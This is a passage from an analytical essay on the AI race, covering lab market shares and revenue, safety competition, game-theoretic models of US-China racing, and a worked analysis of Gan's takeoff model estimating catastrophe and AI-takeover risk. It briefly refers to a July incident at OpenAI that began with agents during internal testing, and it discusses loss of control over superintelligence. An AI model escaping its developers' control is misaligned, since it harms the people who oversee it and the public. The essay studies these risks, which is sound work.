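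A lab can also grow quickly without being first. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is some way down the rankings, but its share of Ramp's customers rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October, a bigger rise than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only one percentage point, so SpaceXAI's growth was probably mostly business stealing, with most of its new customers already paying another lab.

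These percentages are shares of customers, not revenue, and Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A few large customers could move a lot of money without changing the percentages.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how much money is at stake. It rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to share prospectus figures cited in Hetzscholdt (2026), *Anthropic S-1*, an analysis written by ChatGPT. In the third quarter it was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models did less well in practice compared with others. Anthropic was first on the Intelligence Index for much of that quarter, so its customers were evidently judging models by something else.

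If Anthropic had added as many dollars of revenue in the third quarter as in the second, its revenue would have been $18.4 billion, $1.6 billion more than it was. If it had grown by the same percentage, revenue would have been about $28 billion. So the rough patch may have cost Anthropic the equivalent of a tenth to two-thirds of its actual revenue that quarter. The lower figure seems more realistic, because no company more than doubles its revenue every quarter for long, and Mowshowitz also mentions other possible causes of the slowdown, including the season.

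Even in that disappointing quarter, Anthropic took in $5.2 billion more than in the one before. Much of that growth may not have come at rivals' expense, because the market was growing too. Businesses' use of paid AI has risen steadily since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which would leave room for labs in third or fourth place. But total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65 percent in October. If the market stopped growing, a lab could grow only at its rivals' expense, and the race would become more positional.

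### What the best model can charge

A lab can't rely on an old lead for long, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Goldstein and Salib note that in 2025 OpenAI's best public model went from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens in about eight months, while also getting better. Among Ramp's customers, the average price per token fell by 21 percent in a single month in autumn 2026, though a shift towards cheaper models could account for some of that. This summer a small DeepSeek model scored 50 on the Intelligence Index at about 3 cents a task, while the models that beat it cost from 40 cents to $3, as Willison noted.

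Prices for the top models, though, have been rising. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charged more per token for their newer flagship models this spring, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. In July, Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on the Intelligence Index, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind, cost $1.04 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more than Fable 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). But when Google took first place in February, its model cost less than half as much to run as its rivals'.

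Businesses pay for the best models. In October the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5 percent of AI spending in Ramp's data, up from 67.7 percent in September. This is good evidence that it pays to be in the leading group, but weaker evidence that it pays to be first within it, because two companies shared the money and neither was far ahead. The market for AI models is therefore closer to a contest with several large prizes, for the two or three labs at the front, than to a contest with one $90 prize.

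### Can labs compete on safety instead?

Labs probably meet Frank's condition for overspending, which is that rank matters more for capability than for whatever they give up to get it. Anyone can look up how capable a lab's models are, but it is much harder to find out how thoroughly the lab tests for dangerous behaviour or how well it guards its models against theft. We should therefore expect labs to spend too much on capability and too little on safety, even from their own point of view.

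Suppose rank adds 50 percent to the value a lab puts on capability (α = 0.5) and 10 percent to the value it puts on safety (β = 0.1). The lab then acts as if a dollar of capability work were worth about 1.36 times (1.5/1.1) as much as an equally useful dollar of safety work.

Anthropic has tried to make safety count for more in the race. Amodei describes the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and a careful one can still succeed commercially. If it worked, labs would have to match each other's precautions the way they now match each other's benchmark scores. They might spend more on safety than they would jointly choose to, but that would not be bad, because the precautions would also protect people outside the labs.

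The race can work only if outsiders can compare labs on safety. Artificial Analysis now publishes a Safety Index, which it says measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Outsiders can test that, but it reveals little about how a lab controls its agents during internal testing, which is where OpenAI's July break-in began. A lab could therefore improve its ranking without making such an incident less likely.

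Customers would also have to care about safety. Begeek lists performance, price and data restrictions as the reasons businesses switch between labs, but not safety. The break-in didn't visibly drive businesses away from OpenAI either. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in August, and more of Ramp's customers were paying OpenAI in October than in May. But OpenAI had also released better models, and it might have won more customers without the break-in. Anthropic's success is just as hard to interpret, because it had a reputation for caution and was also selling some of the most capable models.

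The response of other labs is a further test. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. If competition on safety were strong, those competitors would have to do the same even without a law. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk both reacted favourably to Amodei's proposals, but reacting favourably doesn't commit a lab to anything. Karpf argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because governments require them, and that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The point about banks is stronger, because a race to the top is supposed to benefit the safer lab, so an advantage for Anthropic would not by itself show that the idea is wrong.

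Amodei also now thinks that investing in precautions isn't enough and that labs have to slow down together. The race to the top may have helped safety work, but it has not slowed the race in capabilities.

### Paying for a chance at a lasting lead

Short leads and falling prices suggest that being first brings a lab only a modest reward. But labs may accept short leads because they hope to gain a permanent one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces the next AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A prospectus isn't neutral evidence, because companies write it partly to attract investors and partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.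 Some of that computing will serve paying customers, so the figure doesn't measure what Anthropic would pay for a lasting lead.

Even a small chance of a lasting lead could justify a lot of spending. If such a lead were worth $10 trillion, and a faster schedule raised a lab's chance of getting it by one percentage point, the schedule would be worth $100 billion. That is more than Anthropic's annual revenue, which is about $67 billion at the third-quarter rate. But a large enough imagined prize would justify almost any spending, so it matters whether a lead could really last.

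Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on whether better models help the leader more than imitation helps the followers. Suppose a lab is three months ahead. Each month, its better models lengthen the lead by 10 percent and imitation shortens it by 20 percent. The lead then shrinks by 10 percent a month, and after a year it is less than one month. If the models lengthened it by 30 percent instead, it would grow by 10 percent a month and exceed nine months within a year. The short leads of the past show that imitation has had the larger effect so far. But they are a poor guide to what happens once AI does much of the research, and Amodei says that AI's contribution to research began to speed up progress sharply only in the summer of 2026.

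If the balance had already shifted, the gaps between labs should have begun to widen by the autumn. Google's rise from tenth place to first after the acceleration began shows that they had not widened among the leading labs. Open-weight models did fall further behind, which would fit a lasting lead for a small group of labs better than one for a single company. But the rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. A lab could use a stronger model for its own research for months before selling it, and the rankings would not reflect its lead until then.

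However, a lab has to decide how much to spend before it knows whether a lead would last, so its spending depends on what it expects. If each lab thinks a rival might pull away for good, each has a reason to keep up, even if no lead would have lasted.

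## Is the rivalry between states more positional than the rivalry between labs?

Governments and labs both fear that a rival will pull ahead and stay there. Governments have more to lose, because falling behind may leave a country unable to defend itself, whereas a lab loses customers.

Security is the classic positional good because a country's safety depends on how its forces compare with a possible attacker's, as in Frank's example of armaments.

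Most of what a country gains from AI in peacetime doesn't depend on being ahead of its rival. If Chinese researchers use AI to find a cancer drug, the drug works just as well for American patients. Economic growth and scientific knowledge also benefit a country whether or not its rival has them. Only a country that is ahead gains military superiority and the power to coerce its rival, for example by threatening to cut off technology the rival depends on.

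Two countries can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. In a security dilemma, a step that one country takes to defend itself also threatens its rival, which arms in response, and both may end up less safe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on this dilemma and note that it is worse when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. They often look alike in AI, where a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. A rival that sees a new data centre going up can't tell which use the owner intends.

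### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham and her co-authors at RAND, an American research organisation, model a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. They assume that exactly one of the countries will develop it. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into limiting risk.

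The country that develops AGI first receives A. The other receives B, the value of using AGI that someone else developed. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either country accelerates, both also suffer an expected harm, c, from misuse, loss of control over the AI or war.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30 percent. If both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 70, halfway between 100 and 40. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Being first is worth 60 more than being second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 12, minus the cost c.

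| | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates alone | 77; the other gets 53 | 62; the other gets 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

When c is 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating brings a country 77 rather than 70 if its rival holds back, and 65 rather than 53 if it doesn't, so both accelerate and end up with 65 each. When c is 20, accelerating brings only 62 rather than 70 if the rival holds back, but still brings 50 rather than 38 if the rival accelerates. Each country then wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, as in an assurance game.

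In general, both accelerate regardless of what the other does when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is the 12 in the example.

Only the gap between A and B matters here, so neither country's decision would change if AI turned out to be so useful that both values rose by 1,000. In the payoff used for labs, the gap corresponds to P, the prize for leading, and c corresponds to D, the shared hazard. If c were zero, both countries could accelerate and still get 70 each, because the model leaves out the money they spend on racing. In RAND's model, the motive for racing is entirely positional, and all the harm comes from the shared hazard.

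The most suspect assumption is that once one country accelerates, the other adds no further danger by joining in. This is why joining in is always the better choice. Suppose instead that each accelerating country separately lowered both countries' payoffs by 20. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 38 by holding back and 30 by accelerating. Both would hold back without having to trust each other. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

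### What repetition changes

Countries can also change pace as they go. In RAND's repeated version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it arrives the countries collect ordinary returns from AI. A country can choose to hold back until the other accelerates, then accelerate permanently. If its rival uses this strategy, a country that accelerates first gets a head start of only one round.

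When c is 5, both countries would accelerate if they chose only once. Over repeated rounds, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in the round when one country cheats, a head start that would be worth 12 is worth only 1.2 on average. Cheating also sets off a lasting race that leaves the cheater 5 worse off, so the country loses more than it gains. It would gain from cheating only if the chance of arrival were above about 42 percent (5/12) a round.

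These figures are for the case where the ordinary returns are the same at either pace. If a country that accelerated alone also earned an extra 5 in any round when AGI didn't arrive, cheating would be worth 5.7 on average, and restraint would break down.

A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. Better monitoring shortens the round and makes cheating less attractive. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI arriving fixed, but they note that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, restraint will become harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

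They also assume that both countries see the danger the same way, but the American and Chinese leaders don't appear to. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more measured and said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Suppose one government puts c at 5 and the other at 20. The less worried government accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried one would prefer that both hold back, but if its rival accelerates, it expects 50 from racing and 38 from restraint, so it races too.

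### Would winning be safe for the winner?

The argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all thinking tasks, assumes that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments understand this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make racing extremely dangerous for the countries that race.

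If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a rival about to lose the race would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was complete. It would hold off only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win. An AI able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage would probably require a sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the result. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

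Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, or assurance game. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better whenever q is above about 11 percent. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

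This low threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. In the RAND example with c at 20, a country would have to be more than 60 percent sure that its rival was holding back before it did better by holding back too. If racing alone were worth more than 10 in Katzke and Futerman's example, a country would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. A government that is confident of controlling its AI and avoiding a war will think that winning alone is worth a lot.

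In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad and thinks only of survival, it goes ahead. Inspections would change that decision only if they reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

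Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other countries could observe from outside. They concede that inspections would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that inspectors could tell military from civilian AI. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they say that the two are often functionally identical, so checking one would expose a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman largely agree about AI in general, which is why they propose limits only on the most advanced projects.

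In the same collection, James Fearon questions whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage. A nuclear power could protect its weapons by using decoys and keeping systems off networks, and an attacker could never test its plan in advance. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that comes second will keep its independence. That makes coming first less valuable and removes the best reason for attacking a rival's data centres. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing everything could still lead them to race or attack.

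### What governments have done

Government actions give some evidence of how much states care about relative standing. The clearest evidence comes from actions that would make little sense if a country cared only about its own benefits from AI and avoiding a shared disaster.

American chip policy comes closest to positional rivalry. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it tried to close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent such chips abroad. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licensing requirements.

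Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule's stated purpose is to "undermine the ability" of companies based in designated countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. American companies lose sales, and American models don't improve, except perhaps because more chips are available at home. Johnson links the rule to growing concern about AI's use in hacking and bioweapon design. That concern could be a reason to keep chips from careless developers anywhere, but the rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered. A careful Chinese lab loses access too, which makes sense only if the United States wants to stay ahead of China or fears what China would do with a lead.

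If the US government cared only about its lead, it would not have licensed chips for sale to China, although Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that those chips were still not moving. Trump has also suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News.

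Official talk of winning is easier to find. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US government's 2025 AI plan, which makes dominance in a global race its main goal. It also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In RAND's terms, Hegseth thinks the gain from accelerating is larger than c.

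Such talk can also be a convenient argument against regulation. Ferguson (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. But the talk has also accompanied real decisions. In May 2026, Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying that "we're leading China" and that nothing should get in the way. He signed a weaker version in June.

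The dispute over distillation is harder to interpret. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Copying a model leaves the original intact but reduces Anthropic's lead. Anthropic would have the same commercial reason to complain about an American competitor. Distillation matters to a government trying to preserve a national lead because it offers a way around the chip rules. A Chinese lab that can't buy enough computing power can still learn from the models of labs that can.

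As with labs, copying makes first place worth less. If copying raised the second country's payoff from 40 to 80, the gain from accelerating in the RAND example would fall from 12 to 4. Both countries would then have reason to hold back, provided they trusted each other, even with c at 5. Chip controls and action against distillation have the opposite effect because they keep the gap wide. One defence of them is that a country with a secure lead can slow down without losing it, but this holds only if the rival has no other way to catch up.

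### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have also spent much of 2026 discussing AI risks. Talks in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed, according to Stan. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua, China's official news agency, gave the same account in *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

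When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

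These agreements would be pointless in a purely positional contest, where anything that helps one side hurts the other. They make sense if both governments fear an accident or an unintended war. But an incident channel doesn't require either country to slow down or give up any of its lead. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). The new chip rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. So far the two countries have cooperated on shared dangers only where they lose little or no relative standing by doing so.

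### Is there really a race?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the idea of an AI race with China is mistaken. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but AI has no finish line. Unless the leading country conquered or crippled its rival, the rival would catch up, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. A leader that goes faster may therefore speed up its followers too.

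Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing know-how, while advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

The leaks are a good reason to think the gap between A and B is smaller than politicians suggest. But an arms race can be positional even if no lead is permanent. A temporary military lead can matter a great deal if a war or crisis happens while it lasts, and a country may keep spending just to avoid being behind when one does. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create a security dilemma, because each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. But a positional race can start this way, so the warning is hardly evidence that there isn't one. Their argument works better against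 the belief that winning would be worth almost any risk.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, is a more direct challenge. It compares AI to electricity and telecommunications, general-purpose technologies whose benefits come from use throughout an economy. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. It argues that the leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and that people wrongly assume their countries must be in one too. The essay warns that this mistake is especially harmful for countries other than the US and China, because it makes their AI policy look like a choice between siding with one or the other.

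This argument is convincing for economic uses. When a business switches from OpenAI to Google, OpenAI loses the revenue, but the American economy still benefits from the AI. Even a country without a frontier lab can use models from abroad. In RAND's terms, B is close to A, so in economic uses the rivalry between states is probably less positional than the rivalry between labs.

The rivalry between states is more positional than the rivalry between labs when it concerns military uses and economic power that a government can use to coerce others. The Bennett School essay itself accuses the United States of using its control over key global infrastructure to punish countries that don't fall in line. A country that relies on foreign chips or models benefits from them only while the supplier allows it, as Chinese companies renting American chips in Southeast Asia have now found. The sceptics'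 arguments therefore limit the positional part of the rivalry to military uses and to technologies that other countries can't easily replace.

A government that hurries for military reasons also speeds up civilian AI, because the same frontier model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. Suppose wide use of AI raises the payoff for the country that finishes second to 80, leaving a purely military gap of 20. The gain from accelerating is then only 4, but both countries will still accelerate if they think the expected damage is less than 4.

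## How much of the speed comes from each force?

Gan's paper, which covers labs, appears to be the only direct attempt to measure how much of the race's speed comes from the contest for position and how much from the shared hazard. Its numbers describe an invented scenario rather than real companies, so they are more useful for showing how the forces combine than how large they are.

### The scenario

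Gan follows a group of labs through a "takeoff", the period in which AI takes over AI research. It begins when a model can do all the engineering work in machine learning and ends when a model outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, which gets 5 percent throughout. Each lab decides only how much goes to capability research, and it decides once for the whole takeoff.

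Progress accelerates even if the lab never changes the share of its compute that it spends on research. Compute doubles every six months, and by the end of the takeoff the same compute produces ten times as much research progress as at the start. But quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so a lab has to cut research compute deeply to slow progress much. Cutting research from 50 percent of the lab's compute to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only about 22.

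Having a capable model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step up in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts the danger at any later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only prolong the labs' exposure to risk, and in Gan's calculations neither racing labs nor labs deciding together would slow down.

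A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing. If there is none, each lab keeps the value of its own business, B, and one lab also wins a prize, P, for commercial leadership. A lab's payoff is

S × d × (P × p + B)

where S is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, d is a discount for having to wait, and p is the lab's chance of winning the prize. These are much the same forces as in the payoff formula at the start, except that Gan multiplies the terms instead of adding them.

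The baseline has three labs and a prize worth three times one lab's own business. Arriving early raises a lab's chance of winning the prize, from 33 percent if all three labs are level to 55 percent if it is a year ahead of both rivals.

### Where a racing lab stops speeding up

Suppose one of the three labs arrives a month later. Discounting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize also drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

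At the speed of the baseline race, a month's delay by one lab raises everyone's chance of survival from 25 percent to 25.7 percent, a relative increase of about 2.75 percent. This gain equals what the lab loses by delaying, so the lab has no reason to speed up or slow down.

If all three labs took a month longer, the chance of survival would rise by about three times as much. Gan calls this the value of a month, V. Strictly speaking, V is the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of danger added up over the takeoff, but for small changes this is the same as the percentage rise in the chance of survival. In this scenario V is larger the faster the labs are going. A racing lab stops speeding up where

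V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and κ is the contest sensitivity. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. The symbol π is the prize's share of the labs' total payoff if nothing goes wrong, or P/(P + NB).

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a contest sensitivity of 0.075 and a prize share of one half, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Gan calls this the lab's hurdle. A racing lab accepts its part of a month's delay by all the labs only if the delay improves safety by at least this much.

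If the labs chose one speed together, they would ignore the prize and count the danger to every lab, so their hurdle would be r, or 0.25 percent. The 8.3 percent hurdle therefore consists of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest.

### Removing one force at a time

The hurdles determine how fast the labs go and how much risk they run. Gan removes the contest by awarding the prize through a lottery, so speed no longer helps any lab win. Gan removes the hazard externality by making each lab count all the risk its research adds for the labs, instead of a third.

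| Forces at work | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the race) | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Replacing the race with a common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12 percent and accounts for 91 percent of that reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

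The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The racing hurdle is the same as

N × (r + κ(N − 1)π/N)

The part in brackets is what a lab gains by arriving a month sooner, 2.75 percent. It is multiplied by N because the lab counts only one Nth of the danger it adds. With N equal to three, removing the hazard externality removes that multiplication and leaves 2.75 percent. Removing the contest instead leaves only the 0.25 percent from discounting in the brackets, and multiplying that by three gives 0.75 percent.

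The racing hurdle is 8 points higher than the common rule's. The hazard externality alone would raise the hurdle by 0.5 points, and the contest alone by 2.5. The other 5 points, more than half of the increase, appear only when both forces are present. The 91 percent figure is correct but easy to misread, because by the same method, removing the hazard externality first closes 61 percent of the gap.

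The order in which the two forces are removed matters less for the length of the takeoff than for risk. A common rule makes the takeoff 51 months longer. Removing the contest accounts for about 73 percent of that increase if it is removed first and 63 percent if it is removed second. Order matters more for risk because most of the danger disappears in the first few years of slowing down, so whichever force is removed first accounts for a larger share of the added safety than of the added time.

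A 75 percent chance of catastrophe is at the high end of what people believe, so Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance at full speed, the figure the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for AI takeover by 2100. Each month of delay then saves less, and the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent. A common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done before removing the hazard externality and 20 percent if done after. The average is 44 percent, so by this measure the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

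This is because a weaker contest is enough to explain a smaller danger. In the 25 percent case, the contest alone gives a hurdle of about 0.6 percent, while the hazard externality alone still gives 0.75 percent.

### How much Gan assumed

The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group supposes that there are three frontier companies and that a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75 percent risk of AI taking over. It also supposes that regulation based on outside risk assessments would reduce this risk to about 40 percent. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about them.

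Gan also assumes that the 40 percent is the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and uses it to estimate how much safety knowledge a month of research adds. But the AI Futures Project had in mind a system of risk limits rather than a single pause. The 69-month figure depends heavily on Gan's assumption, because the value of delaying depends on how much labs learn during the delay.

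The larger difficulty is that Gan also assumed the speed of the race. In the baseline, racing labs spend half their compute on research because Gan chose the contest sensitivity that produces this result. The contest's contribution is therefore whatever remains of the 8.3 percent after subtracting those of discounting and the hazard externality. Gan acknowledges that this assumption largely determines the split. Changing the prize and then refitting the contest sensitivity can't test the split, because the assumed speed fixes only their product.

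If the danger really is 75 percent, labs know this, and they still spend half their compute on research, then something besides impatience and indifference to rivals' losses must be making them hurry. Those two factors give a hurdle of 0.75 percent, about a tenth of what is needed. The additional factor need not be the prize.

Some of the speed could come from ordinary revenue. Gan leaves out what labs earn from customers during the takeoff, although much of Anthropic's recent growth may have come from new demand rather than from customers taken from rivals. Suppose arriving a month sooner also brought each lab 1 percent more in business that no competitor lost. Discounting and revenue would then be worth 1.25 percent a month. Racing labs would count three times that, or 3.75 percent, which would leave 4.5 percent for the contest instead of 7.5. The labs' joint hurdle would also rise to 1.25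 percent. The contest's share of the difference between the two hurdles would fall from 94 percent to 64 percent, and a common rule would allow faster progress.

Labs may also hurry because they think the danger is small. At a full-speed risk of 20 percent, removing the contest first closes 58 percent of the gap, and at 15 percent it closes 35 percent. The contest's share reaches zero at a risk of about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to make labs spend half their compute on research. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys asked about AI in general, and a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous, but labs act on the risk they believe in. If they believe the risk is 10 percent when it is really 75 percent, they could race this hard with no prize, and Gan's method would wrongly attribute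 the effect of their optimism to competition.

An experiment offers some evidence that doesn't depend on these assumptions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up several hundred people to race for at least five rounds. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and earned them more money. The more often players chose unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

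People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. They chose it more often after their opponent had just done so, which fits a contest but also simple imitation. The evidence that falling behind made people less careful, the finding that gave the paper its title, is weaker. It was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after the effects they had planned to test failed to appear. Since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, the experiment provides evidence about rivalry but not about the hazard externality.

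### When the inputs change

Gan's split between the forces changes less than the speeds do when the assumptions change. If the prize is a quarter of the total instead of half, and the contest sensitivity stays the same, labs cut research from 50 percent of compute to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Halving the contest sensitivity instead has the same effect. If the prize is three-quarters of the total, labs move all the compute they were using to serve customers into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. Removing the contest first still closes 86 percent of the gap with the small prize and 92 percent with the large one.

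So a moderate change in the reward for being first could greatly change the danger. In the baseline, a month's head start adds less than two percentage points to a lab's chance of winning, which is far from winner-takes-all. Nobody has measured the real figure. The frequent changes of leader in 2025 and 2026 suggest a month's lead is worth little in today's market, but labs could expect it to be worth much more during a takeoff.

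The length of the takeoff also affects speed more than it affects the split. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule stretches it to 84 months. In that case, removing the contest first closes 65 of the 71 percentage points between racing and the common rule. A much shorter takeoff is a problem for the method, because below about 13 months no level of contest sensitivity makes labs settle on spending half their compute on research.

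This happens because a short takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months. Each month spent with a dangerous model then carries more risk, so hurrying has a safety benefit of its own. In the 18-month takeoff, another month of learning is worth 10.8 percent and the extra exposure subtracts 2.6, leaving the 8.3 percent (the figures are rounded). In a nine-month takeoff, the learning is worth 11.0 percent but the exposure subtracts 6.4, so a month of delay is worth only 4.6 percent. With the original contest sensitivity, labs in the nine-month takeoff put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research. Removing the contest first still closes 91 percent of the gap.

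In the variations Gan tried one at a time, removing the contest first closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. The average over both orders fell below half only when the danger at full speed was 25 percent. These checks are reassuring about most of the inputs, but the estimate of danger, which people disagree about most, makes the largest difference.

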